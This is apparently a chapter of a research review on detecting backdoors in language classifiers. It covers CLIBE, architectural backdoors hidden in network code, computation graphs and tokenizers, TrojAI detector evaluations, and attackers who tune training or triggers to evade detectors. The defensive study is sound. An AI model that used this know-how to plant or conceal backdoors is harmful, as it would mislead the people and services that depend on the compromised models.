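Suppose a news classifier has four labels, with sums of 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.0. Then Q = 1.7 / 1.9 = 0.89, which is above the usual 5% cutoff of about 0.83 for four values. The label with the sum of 4.0 is therefore a suspected target.

This test is of little use for sentiment or toxicity classifiers, because with two labels the distance and the range are the same, so Q is always 1. The argument also assumes that the activations entering the final layer are never negative, which is true of many image networks but not of a standard BERT. Reference models still help, because they show how much the sums vary in clean networks.

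### Why a small change to the weights can expose a backdoor

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alters a classifier's weights and tests how the classifier reacts. It looks for what it calls dynamic backdoors, which are triggered by a property of the whole text and don't require any particular word. The method needs the weights and ordinary texts, but no triggered texts or backdoored reference models.

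A model with a style backdoor has learned to assign the target label based on either the meaning of the text or its style, and the style overrides the meaning. On ordinary text, the neurons that respond to the style are mostly inactive. Zeng and colleagues argue that a small, well-chosen change to the weights can activate these neurons without the trigger, and that the model will then give the target label to almost any text.

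A clean model has no such shortcut. An optimiser can still find a change that makes it mislabel a few chosen texts, but that change is more likely to depend on quirks of those texts and to affect other texts unevenly.

Zeng and colleagues tested this idea by altering the weights of ten clean and ten backdoored models. They then measured the curvature of the loss around the altered weights, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move a little further. The curvature was much lower in the backdoored models. Low curvature often accompanies good generalisation.

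### The optimisation problem

CLIBE tests every pair of a source label s and a suspected target label t. For each pair, it takes up to 500 ordinary texts that the suspect model confidently assigns to s. It uses 80 of them to find the change to the weights and the remaining 420 to see how well the change generalises.

The change affects one attention layer, the fourth of 12 in BERT. It applies to the three tables that produce the queries, the keys and the values (the vectors that attention passes between tokens). Each altered table is

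W′ = (1 + δ) ⊙ W

where W is the original table, δ holds the relative change to each weight, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. CLIBE then searches for the δ that minimises

Σ max(m(x), −κ) − λ Σ Σ cos(h(x), h(x′))

subject to ‖each column of δ‖ ≤ ε

The sums run over the 80 texts. In the first part, m(x) is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of t, so it is negative when the model predicts t. κ is 1, so a text stops affecting this part once the logit of t is 1 above the next highest. The second part favors similar final vectors h(x) across all 80 texts, which a trigger would produce. Its weight λ is 1.

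The limit ε prevents changes so large that any model would give every text the same label. For BERT, ε is 2. A column has 768 entries, so a change spread evenly over a column could alter each weight by at most 2 / √768, or about 7%. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, Zeng and colleagues set ε to 1.1 and altered the fifth layer.

Even a limited change can fit 80 texts too closely. CLIBE therefore lets the change affect only the first ten tokens of each text. After the altered layer, CLIBE replaces the vectors of all other tokens with those the unaltered model computed for another text from the same class.

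### The decision rule

CLIBE applies the change to the other 420 texts and calculates how far the suspected target is ahead:

d(x) = logit of t − highest logit among the other labels

It does this 20 times for each text, mixing in a different random text each time, which gives 8,400 values. It sorts them into intervals 0.5 wide and calculates the entropy

H(s, t) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of values in interval i. Low entropy means that the change affected the texts in much the same way. CLIBE flags the model if

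min H(s, t) < 2.0

with the minimum taken over all pairs of labels. A four-label classifier has 12 pairs. With four or more labels, CLIBE saves time by running a quarter of the optimisation on every pair and finishing only the three most promising.

For example, suppose there are only ten values. If five fall in one interval and five in the next, the entropy is ln 2 = 0.69, and CLIBE flags the model. If each value falls in a different interval, the entropy is ln 10 = 2.30, and CLIBE does not flag the model. In a real comparison of two toxicity classifiers, the entropy was 1.11 for one with a style backdoor and 2.89 for a clean one.

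The threshold comes from the standard normal distribution, which has an entropy of about 2.1 with these intervals. Zeng and colleagues use entropy instead of the average of d(x) because an attacker could train a backdoor to produce the target label with low confidence, which would reduce the average. But entropy ignores where the values lie, so a model whose values clustered tightly around −3 would also get a low score, even though the change had failed to produce the target label.

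### What the theorem assumes

Zeng and colleagues also prove that a backdoored model can be easier to push toward the target label than a clean one, but the proof concerns a much simpler network than BERT. It makes these assumptions:

- There are two equally common labels, −1 and +1, and +1 is the attacker's target.
- A text is a sequence of independent random vectors from a normal distribution with mean µ for label +1 and −µ for label −1.
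- The trigger replaces the first vector with one whose mean has shifted at right angles to µ, by less than 18% of the length of µ.
- The network has one hidden layer with a single weight vector, and fixed positive output weights that add up to 1.
- Training finds the best possible weights for both models, with a penalty on large weights.
- Both models are accurate, the backdoor works, and µ is long enough.

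Let r be the largest change allowed, as a fraction of the length of the hidden weight vector. The theorem sets r to √2 times the relative size of the trigger's shift, so r is below 1/4. Let η be the error that the models stay within on nearly all texts. For nearly all texts with label −1, the theorem shows that

- the clean model's output is at most −1/2 + 3η/2 after any change of this size
- some change of this size raises the backdoored model's output to at least 1 − 1.01η

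A positive output means the target label. If η is 0.1, the clean model's output stays at or below −0.35, while the backdoored model's can reach about 0.90.

The theorem makes the idea behind CLIBE more plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works on real classifiers. The simple network has no attention that adapts to the text, and the trigger affects only one position, whereas a style changes the whole text. The theorem also shows only that a suitable change exists, not that an optimiser working from 80 texts will find it.

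### Accuracy on style triggers

To create style backdoors, Zeng and colleagues used a language model to rewrite texts in the style of formal writing, song lyrics or poetry. One rewritten complaint about a vet's bill reads "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles". They poisoned 10% of the training data, and in every group of models the backdoors succeeded on an average of at least 94% of triggered texts.

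The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected. For each row, the researchers tested 40 backdoored models and 40 clean ones. FreeEagle and MM-BD are detectors from image classification that look for a label with an unusual score.

| Classifier | CLIBE | PICCOLO | Falling temperature | FreeEagle | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 100% | 15% | 32.5% | 35% | 15% |
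| BERT, Yelp reviews | 100% | 45% | 42.5% | 35% | 5% |
| BERT, toxicity | 95% | 15% | 0% | 32.5% | 5% |
| BERT, news topics | 97.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 37.5% | 35% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 92.5% | 15% | 2.5% | 50% | 35% |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 90% | 0% | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 85% | 0% | 7.5% | 70% | 7.5% |

Overall, CLIBE detected 304 of the 320 models with style backdoors (95%) and wrongly flagged 11 of the 320 clean ones (3.4%). The next best method, FreeEagle, detected 151 of the backdoored models. The comparison favored the older methods, because Zeng and colleagues chose each one's threshold to give its best results on the test models, allowing up to 10% false positives, while CLIBE used the same threshold throughout. CLIBE's false positives were unevenly spread, with four of the 11 among the 40 clean RoBERTa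 toxicity classifiers.

CLIBE was less reliable when a style backdoor's trigger was a sentence structure. Of 320 models with the *Hidden Killer* attack, it detected 285 (89%) and PICCOLO detected 94. PICCOLO's result contradicts its developers' earlier results, which depended on phrases such as "when you". In the new tests, "when you" changed the label of only 41% of film reviews, and adding "if you" raised this to 63%.

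Zeng and colleagues argue that PICCOLO succeeds only when the inspector happens to choose sentences on which such phrases work. If a phrase works on 60% of 400 sentences and the inspector picks 20 at random, there is a 0.3% chance that it works on at least 18 of them, which is PICCOLO's 90% threshold. This convincingly explains why the phrases often fail, but the original tests used different models and settings, so it may not explain the whole discrepancy.

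CLIBE detected 46 of 48 news classifiers with a backdoor that is triggered by a writing style and affects only texts from one class. The best older method detected 32. When the trigger was a sentence structure, CLIBE detected only 28 of 48.

### Cost and requirements

The table gives the average time per model on one RTX 3090 graphics card, in seconds.

| Classifier | CLIBE | PICCOLO | Falling temperature |
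|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, two labels | 379 | 350 | 206 |
| RoBERTa, two labels | 401 | 537 | 259 |
| BERT, four labels | 775 | 738 | 464 |
| RoBERTa, four labels | 806 | 1,208 | 583 |

Halving the number of optimisation passes reduced the time for a four-label BERT model from 775 to 595 seconds. The shortened method still detected 92.5% of the style backdoors in those models, compared with 97.5% for the full method.

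The inspector also needs suitable texts. Zeng and colleagues started with 750,000 Wikipedia passages and kept those that a model trained for the same task classified with high confidence. That model can itself have a backdoor. Texts written by ChatGPT also worked and cost six dollars in total. Replacing 20% of the passages with texts containing the trigger made little difference, because a backdoored model assigns those texts to the target label, so CLIBE leaves them out when it tests the attacker's pair of labels.

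CLIBE needs a few clean reference models to set ε. Zeng and colleagues used eight news classifiers for BERT and eight for RoBERTa, then applied the same settings to the sentiment and toxicity classifiers. An inspector with a different kind of network would have to tune ε again. The researchers report using 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models across all their experiments, so the evidence for these two networks is extensive.

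### Using CLIBE on names and phrases

For backdoors triggered by fixed words, Zeng and colleagues combine CLIBE with PICCOLO. They add the best words PICCOLO finds to the ordinary texts, then alter the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, so that the change can strengthen the effect of those words.

On film-review classifiers with long phrases as triggers, combining PICCOLO with CLIBE detected 80% of 40 backdoored models, compared with 70% for PICCOLO alone. With single-word triggers, both approaches detected 95%. In one model, the trigger was "intense felt constitutions immensity", but PICCOLO found only "invidiousness forsaken", which changed 62.5% of labels. This was below PICCOLO's threshold, but CLIBE was able to expose the backdoor by starting from that phrase.

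Unlike these classifier tests, a test on generative models used contested names. The researchers used Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's spinning attack to make models write toxic text when a prompt contained a trigger such as "Trump", "Twitter" or "David Attenborough". CLIBE detected 152 of 160 backdoored models without a list of names, and its false positive rate was at most 5% for any type of model. The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

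This version replaces the list of names with an assumption about the attacker's aim. It attaches a toxicity classifier to the suspect model and looks for a change in the weights that makes the output toxic. To find a model that praises a politician, the inspector would have to attach a sentiment classifier instead. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to extend to backdoors that always produce the same text, the kind BAIT was built to find.

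Like a style trigger, a topic trigger is a property of the whole text, so CLIBE might detect topic backdoors. The study did not test this.

### The suspicious models on Hugging Face

Zeng and colleagues also ran CLIBE on 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and it flagged three. At the false positive rate in the style tests, CLIBE would flag one or two of 49 clean models, so three flags would not be surprising even if none of the models had a backdoor.

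The researchers then tested the three models with texts containing possible triggers. Two of the models, with scores of about 1.9, made few mistakes and were probably false positives. The third, a BERT toxicity classifier, scored 1.1, almost the same as the toxicity classifier with a planted style backdoor. The BERT classifier misclassified 96% of texts that contained a "perplexity trigger", a passage that a language model writes to continue the original text. These passages are often repetitive, with several sentences that begin the same way. When the researchers checked in April 2024, users had downloaded the classifier more than 190,000 times in the previous month.

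A public forum post about what appears to be the same scan describes two models as likely to contain backdoors, the toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier for film reviews, but in the paper only the toxicity classifier is a strong suspect. The paper does not state what the other two flagged models were for, so it is unclear whether the film-review classifier is one of them, and the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against the toxicity classifier.

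The forum post concedes that the test texts could be adversarial examples, but argues that they point to a backdoor because other classifiers label them correctly. That comparison shows that the weakness is specific to the suspicious models, but not that anyone planted it. It could be a natural trojan. A toxicity classifier trained on data in which repetitive text was nearly always harmless might behave the same way.

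Nobody appears to have confirmed a planted backdoor in either classifier, and the paper presents the one in the toxicity classifier as a hypothesis. Hugging Face thanked the researchers and suggested that they discuss the model on its forum, but the paper reports no investigation by the company. Poisoned examples in the training data, or an admission by whoever trained the model, would confirm that the backdoor was planted. Even without that evidence, moderators have good reason not to use the toxicity classifier, because it lets through almost any abusive comment followed by a few machine-written sentences.

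## Checking the network definition

A backdoor can be in the code that defines a network rather than in its weights. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) added backdoors to image classifiers by editing only this code. After identical training, the backdoored networks had the same weights as clean ones, so no analysis of the weights could have told them apart.

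A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the connections between them. BERT's architecture specifies 12 layers, the steps within each layer and where each result goes next. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. Developers write the architecture as code, which software can convert into a computation graph that lists every operation with its inputs and outputs. ONNX is a common file format for these graphs.

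### How an extra path creates a backdoor

A clean text classifier gets from the text to the label through its trained layers:

tokens → trained layers → label scores → label

An architectural backdoor adds a second path:

tokens → fixed check for the trigger → label scores

The check has no trained weights. On ordinary text it outputs zero, which leaves the label scores unchanged. When the trigger is present, it outputs a number large enough to override the trained layers. Suppose those layers give a review a score of 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". The check adds 100 to "negative", so the label becomes "negative". It would still be "negative" if retraining changed the two scores to 8 and −5.

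Training cannot disable the check, because the check has no weights to adjust. The trained layers could learn to cancel its effect, but only if the check activated during training, and clean training texts rarely contain the trigger.

### Survival after retraining

An architectural backdoor survives even if the buyer discards the weights and trains again from random ones on clean data. Doing so would remove a backdoor in the weights, though ordinary retraining might not.

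Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They added a path from the input image to a late layer of an image classifier, with a small checkerboard pattern as the trigger. They then reset all the weights and trained the network to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The checkerboard still reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. Two backdoors stored in weights had no effect after the same reset and retraining.

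That first design worked only with a checkerboard trigger, and the attacker could not choose which wrong label the network gave. Langford and colleagues removed both limits. They described 12 types of architectural backdoor, all of which worked on every triggered image without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones. Ten needed between 6 and 22 extra lines of code. Eleven slowed the network by 3.5% to 8%, which a buyer would be unlikely to notice without a clean copy to compare it with.

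*Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) extends the idea to text classifiers. The extra component adds a large amount of random noise to the network's internal numbers when a trigger word ("Mike", "subsequently" or "are") appears. The table gives the accuracy of the paper's BERT classifiers.

| Task | Labels | Ordinary text | Triggered text | Random guessing |
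|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news topics | 20 | 86.2% | 9.3% | 5% |
| Emotions | 6 | 92.6% | 23.6% | 17% |
| News topics | 4 | 92.8% | 34.1% | 25% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 94.0% | 54.4% | 50% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 90.9% | 60.9% | 50% |

Retraining the classifiers on a different dataset barely changed the effect. But the attacker cannot choose the label, and in a two-label task a random answer is right half the time. Miah and Bi acknowledge that this makes the attack weaker on sentiment classification.

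The noise could also expose the backdoor. The component adds a little noise even when the trigger is absent, so running the same text twice should give slightly different probabilities. An ordinary classifier gives the same probabilities each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. This test would not work on backdoors without randomness, such as those of Langford and colleagues.

Researchers have since built architectural backdoors into larger models. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) adds one to the exported computation graphs of text-generating models. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) does the same for models that process both images and text.

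### Comparing the computation graph with a trusted one

To check a graph, the inspector needs a reference, ideally one exported from a trusted implementation of the same architecture with the same software and settings. A description in a paper is less useful because legitimate implementations often differ from it. Langford and colleagues note that PyTorch's version of ResNet18, a popular image network, differs from both the original paper and a widely used community version.

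Software can then match the operations in the two graphs, and the inspector has to explain any that don't match. Some extra operations are legitimate, such as those that store numbers at lower precision to save memory. BERT's 12 layers all perform the same operations, so an extra one in a single layer should stand out even without a reference graph.

Following the text through the graph also helps. A standard BERT classifier uses the token numbers only to look up word vectors and to work out the length of the text, so any other operation that reads them needs an explanation. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any network with a direct path from input to output that avoids the trained weights, and a standard BERT classifier has no such path. This rule would catch the simplest designs but miss one of Langford and colleagues' backdoors, which takes only the network's own output scores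 as its input.

The popular viewing tool torchviz displays only the components that have weights, so most architectural backdoors do not appear in its diagrams. Langford and colleagues found more than 1,000 ways to build the same basic logical step from standard operations, so banning suspicious combinations of operations is not enough. They suggest instead banning all long chains of operations without weights, except chains known to be harmless.

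The Alan Turing Institute survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) concludes that graph inspection can find obvious extra branches but often misses backdoors whose parts are spread over many layers. A compiler, the program that turns a graph into machine code, can also insert a backdoor after the inspector has approved the graph. Langford and colleagues therefore recommend checking the graph after all automatic optimisation, although optimisation makes it harder to read.

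A simpler check is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Buyers often hash only the weights, which misses any change to the graph. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph, publishing the hashes of trusted models and comparing deployed models with them automatically. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since its publisher computed the hash, but the original could already contain a backdoor. Exporting the model again with newer software could also change the hash harmlessly.

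### Automated scans and proofs

Childress and colleagues describe Guardian, a commercial scanner from Protect AI that looks for known patterns in model files. In six months it examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues of all kinds across 51,700 models. It labelled one public file, SoccerTwos.onnx, as containing an architectural backdoor. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches it found, so Childress and colleagues do not count them as confirmed backdoors.

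Software can prove that a graph is safe from one narrow kind of attack. Services often process several users' requests together in a batch, and a malicious architecture can let one user's request read or change another's result. On a moderation service, one person's comment could change the label of someone else's. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that checks for such leaks. It numbers the users and works out, operation by operation, which of them could have influenced each value. For each value, it needs to store only the lowest and highest of those users' numbers. If both are 3, only user 3 could have influenced the value, but if they are 3 and 7, at least two users could have.

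Küchler and colleagues ran the program on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were free of leaks and found leaks in 269. All of these leaks came from a standard operation for reducing precision and appear to be unintentional. The other 1,050 files received neither result. The program requires the size of every table in advance and a rule for every operation. Each proof also covers only one set of input sizes, so it could miss a backdoor that activates at another size.

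The same method cannot rule out ordinary backdoors. Any influence of one user's text on another user's label is a fault, but a text is supposed to affect its own label, and tracing that influence does not show whether it comes from the text's meaning or from a trigger.

### Reviewing the loading code and the tokenizer

Some models come with their own Python code, which Hugging Face's software downloads and runs if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains that this code runs automatically while the model loads and has full access to the user's machine. The inspector should read the code before loading the model, or load the model on an isolated machine. Hugging Face's software already includes the code for BERT, so a classifier described as standard BERT is suspicious if it needs this option.

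Reading the code can reveal an altered architecture, or a step that changes the text before the network receives it. It can miss changes in packages that the code imports. Attackers can disguise code with letters from other alphabets that look like English ones. Langford and colleagues hid one backdoor this way, and only one of six reviewers found it, even though the code editor displayed a warning. Searching for non-ASCII characters would find every such letter.

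The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, needs its own check. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that replaces only the tokenizer, using a malicious version that changes how chosen words are handled and treats all others normally. If it gave "awful" the number for "lovely", the classifier would process every "awful" as "lovely", even though its weights and graph were clean. Trigger inversion would probably miss this because it searches for tokens directly, without using the tokenizer.

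It is safest to use the tokenizer from the original public model. If the developer has changed the vocabulary for a good reason, the inspector can compare the two vocabularies entry by entry. The rules for splitting text may also differ, so the inspector should run both tokenizers on a large set of texts that includes every name on the candidate list. The inspector could still miss a difference that affects only a rare word outside those texts.

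### Moving the weights to a trusted implementation

An inspector can remove many architectural backdoors, without having to find them, by loading only the supplied model's weights into a trusted implementation of the architecture. The new copy does not contain the backdoor's extra path. If that path had no effect on ordinary text, the copy should be just as accurate.

Every table of weights should have a matching place in the trusted implementation, and a leftover table is a warning sign. For example, Briglia and colleagues' backdoor stores an extra list of numbers with the weights, and a standard implementation would have no place for it.

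The inspector can also run a topic probe on both the supplied model and the rebuilt one. Their outputs should agree for every name, apart from rounding. If a name changes the label only in the supplied model, the difference must come from the code, the graph or the tokenizer. Ordinary bias cannot be the cause, because the two models have the same weights. This comparison avoids the main difficulty in interpreting a topic probe, but it works only if the trigger is among the names tested.

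Rebuilding is harder when the supplier provides only an exported graph, because exporting can rename, merge or round the weights. It is impossible when the architecture is new and has no trusted implementation. It also offers no protection if the compiler that processes the rebuilt model is compromised.

In those cases, a filter on internal activations may help. Briglia and colleagues compare each layer's activations with the next layer's and look for unusual jumps. On one task their filter flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones. On another it flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs and 9.9% of clean ones.

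### Are architectural backdoors easy to find?

TrojAI excluded architectural backdoors from its programme. Reese and colleagues argue that these are easier for inspectors to find than backdoors in weights. Most models use well-known published architectures, so a supplier would have to justify any deviation, and checking the definition on delivery is "relatively straightforward".

Two studies of human reviewers seem to contradict this. Langford and colleagues recruited 11 students and researchers from a university computer science department and gave them two minutes to examine each network definition. The reviewers knew a definition might contain a backdoor. They found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews (37%). In 10 of 25 reviews of clean networks, they suspected harmless code, most often the routine code for downloading weights.

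Briglia and colleagues gave 14 practitioners a clean and a backdoored definition of each of two models. The backdoor made up 1% to 1.5% of the file. They first had 15 minutes to choose the version of each model they preferred, with no mention of backdoors. Eight chose the backdoored version of one model, ten chose the backdoored version of the other, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors. A real inspector might also have to find the right file among many.

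Both groups of researchers caution that their samples are too small for statistical conclusions, and a professional inspector would take longer than a few minutes. But the studies are good evidence that a quick reading of the code is unreliable. They are weaker evidence against TrojAI's position, which depends on comparing the definition with a known original. The participants in the 2026 study had a clean version of each file but did not know which one it was.

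TrojAI's view is therefore reasonable for a standard BERT classifier, where software can do the comparison and the inspector can replace the supplied code. It is much less convincing for a custom architecture, where the inspector has little choice but to read the code. Reese and colleagues also give no test results for this claim, and neither reviewer study measured how many backdoors an automatic comparison would find.

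Language models might read code better than hurried people. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave their six backdoored definitions to two chatbots. Google's Bard identified many of the backdoors but also flagged harmless code, while the free version of ChatGPT found none. Current models are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to how well they would do.

### Backdoored weights in a standard architecture

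A model that passes all these checks can still have a backdoor in its weights. Data poisoning changes the weights but not the operations that use them, so comparing Lyu and colleagues' backdoored sentiment models with BERT's published architecture would not reveal the backdoors.

*(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an image classifier whose clean and attacked versions have the same sequence of operations, the same table sizes and the same file size of 42.65 megabytes. Moving the weights to a trusted implementation does not remove a backdoor like this, because the backdoor is in the weights.

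## Performance on unfamiliar models and against informed attackers

Researchers usually test a backdoor detector on models much like the ones they developed it on. An inspector may instead get a model that someone trained in an unusual way, or one whose maker knew how the detector works. Accuracy can fall even when nobody is trying to evade the detector.

### Overfitting in TrojAI

A detector overfits when it memorises the models its developers used and then does worse on new ones. It can also be too specialised, doing well in one round of a competition but badly in others. Reese and colleagues report tests for both problems, all on image classifiers.

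To test for specialisation, TrojAI's test team took the detectors that contractors had entered in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on the models from all three rounds. Purdue's August entries did well on the August models, worse on the December ones and poorly on the February ones. An entry from Arm and the University of California San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on the others.

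By February, some of Purdue's entries also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But by then the team could learn from those older models, and an inspector needs a detector that works on models its developers have never seen.

To test for overfitting, the team compared each February detector's scores on the published training models, the sealed test models and a held-out set. Three of Purdue's early entries did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and was the first to reach the round's target. Combining detectors from several contractors raised scores on the test models, but the gains were less reliable on the held-out set.

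### The sentiment models that detectors misjudged

The test team also looked for properties that made a model hard to judge. It left out the first sentiment round, which contractors had solved immediately and which contained the mislabelled clean models. For the second round, in April 2021, it chose the eight best detectors, which had an average ROC-AUC of 0.907, and ran them on models the detectors' developers had not seen. It then fitted a decision tree to each detector's results to see which of 18 model properties best predicted whether the detector would be right.

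The table gives the detectors' average accuracy for the properties that mattered most. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| Property of the model | Accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training epochs | fewer than 94: 89.4% | 94 or more: 81.4% |
| Accuracy on training texts | below 89.5%: 91.0% | 89.5% or more: 84.3% |
| Accuracy on validation texts | below 84.8%: 93.2% | 84.8% or more: 87.7% |
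| Language network | others: 89.7% | DistilBERT: 84.8% |
| Triggers | none: 92.0% | at least one: 84.8% |

The choice of review collection made almost no difference, which helps an inspector who doesn't know what data a developer used. But the detectors did worse on more accurate models, which is a weakness because an attacker wants the backdoored model to be accurate.

These are correlations, and some of them change from round to round. In the mixed round of January 2022, detectors were right 97.3% of the time on models trained for at least 26 epochs and 83.6% of the time on the others, although the higher figure comes from only 75 judgements. Detectors struggled with phrase triggers in that round. They were right 65.6% of the time on models with one type, which the programme labelled "ScPhrase" and apparently used in sentiment classifiers, compared with 84.8% for all other models. Like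 these triggers, many contested names are several words long.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker does not always need a high attack success rate. If a backdoor in a moderation classifier works on 30% of triggered comments, someone who posts five different comments with the trigger has an 83% chance of getting at least one past the classifier, assuming the attempts are independent. Such a backdoor may also take less poisoned training data to plant.

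TrojAI normally excluded weak backdoors, but Reese and colleagues describe two tests on models that NIST had trained and then left out. One test used question-answering models. A backdoored model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 on triggered questions to enter the official round, and most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The team ran every detector entered up to March 2024 on these models and the original clean ones. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so the detectors did nearly as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

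The other test used large language models, and its results were worse. The official round required an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. The team found 12 models that performed well on ordinary tasks but whose triggers all fell short of 95%. Four detectors that had perfect scores in the official round varied widely on these 12 models, and the worst scored close to chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that a perfect benchmark score can depend on the strength of the backdoors.

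Neither test included text classifiers. Among detectors for text classifiers, AttenTD considers only words that change at least 90% of labels, and PICCOLO's main test has the same cutoff, so a backdoor that works 70% of the time could escape both. A topic probe is less likely to miss a backdoor that works only some of the time, because a name that flips 30% of negative reviews would still stand out from names that flip almost none.

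### Training intensity

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, studied how the intensity of a classifier's training on poisoned texts affects detection. They argue that standard benchmarks use settings that make backdoors strong and training quick. A real attacker trains the model only once and may accept longer training or a weaker backdoor if the result is harder to detect.

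They used RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews (SST-2) and hate speech (a dataset called HSOL). The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and a sentence structure. They planted each backdoor in three ways:

| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | half the moderate rate | when the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | moderate | when the attack success rate reached 70% |
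| Aggressive | 3% | five times the moderate rate | after 200 epochs |

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Apart from the 200 epochs, these settings are fairly ordinary. TrojAI's own models had poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, and their learning rates ranged from the moderate rate used here to four times that rate.

Yan and colleagues tested PICCOLO, the falling-temperature method and a weight-statistics detector, a random forest that they trained on 100 reference models, half of them with backdoors. They first checked all three on 140 TrojAI sentiment models. PICCOLO correctly identified 81% of the backdoored models, and the other two detectors each identified 69%. All three correctly identified between 83% and 100% of the clean models.

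Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, on HSOL, the weight-statistics detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training worked better than conservative training against that detector and the falling-temperature method, but worse against PICCOLO.

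PICCOLO also found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors on SST-2, although it scored 81% on the TrojAI models. A method can therefore have a good benchmark average and still fail almost completely on one dataset. PICCOLO's 90% cutoff may partly explain the failure, since training stopped once these backdoors worked on 70% of texts.

### Why the detectors failed

The weight-statistics detector learned to recognize backdoored models from reference models trained with ordinary settings. Aggressive training moved the weights much further from their starting point. When Yan and colleagues plotted the detector's features, the aggressively trained models lay far from the backdoored models in the reference set, so the detector had no relevant examples to learn from.

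Trigger inversion, which searches for a string with a low loss, failed for two different reasons. For a sentence trigger, the loss at the real trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training. A search could therefore find the real trigger and still reject it because its loss looked too high for a backdoor. The 5.0 figure is puzzling because the attack works on 70% of texts, so the remaining 30% would need an average loss of about 15. The loss and the success rate may have been measured on different texts or with the trigger in different positions.

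Aggressive training caused the opposite problem. The model learned to respond to the exact trigger and to almost nothing near it. The loss was nearly flat in a large region around the trigger, so the gradients could not guide the search.

Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the reference set, but they did not test this. Their main results also cover only backdoored models. A clean classifier trained for 200 epochs might look just as unusual, and a detector that learned to flag such models could produce many false positives. The study used one network and two datasets, which is enough to show that the detectors are fragile but not to estimate how often they would fail in practice.

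### What an informed attacker can change

An adaptive attacker can go further and target the assumption behind a particular detector.

A topic probe relies on the trigger being on the candidate list. An attacker can choose a name that few people would list, and this doesn't necessarily weaken the backdoor. "Mozilla" was a rare word in the training articles for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summarisation models. As a trigger, it raised the share of positive summaries by 29.5 percentage points, slightly more than "Twitter" did. However, an obscure name appears in fewer texts, so the backdoor is triggered less often.

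The probe also assumes that the trigger causes a large shift in the output. An attacker can train the model to keep its output nearly the same with and without the trigger, but this weakens the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's training method already includes a term that keeps the outputs similar, and they measured the effect of increasing its influence. The table shows one series of their models. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote.

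| Pressure to keep the summary unchanged | Positive summaries with the trigger | Positive summaries without it | ROUGE-1 with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 72.5% | 41.1% | 38.7 |
| Weak | 45.3% | 41.1% | 41.4 |
| Medium | 41.9% | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| Strong | 41.1% | 41.0% | 41.9 |
| Strongest | 40.8% | 40.9% | 41.9 |

At the strongest setting the trigger had no useful effect, so there was nothing left to detect. The "weak" row is more worrying, because a slant of about four percentage points could still matter to someone whose model summarises millions of articles. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give no detection scores for these models, so it is unclear whether their defence would have caught the "weak" one.

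An attacker has less room to trade effectiveness for stealth with a classifier, because the attacker wants to change the label, which is what the probe measures. The main way to keep the average shift small is to make the backdoor act only under some further condition. If that condition holds in 5% of the carrier sentences, the average shift cannot exceed 0.05, which is below the cutoff of 0.073 in the earlier example. The condition also makes the backdoor work less often in real use, unless the attacker writes the texts being classified.

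Trigger inversion assumes that the real trigger has a low loss and that gradients lead towards it. An attacker can train the model so that one of these assumptions fails, as the training-intensity study showed. Yan and colleagues also cite earlier work that, for the same purpose, made triggers stop working when slightly altered. The drawback for the attacker is that a misspelt or shortened name may no longer activate the backdoor.

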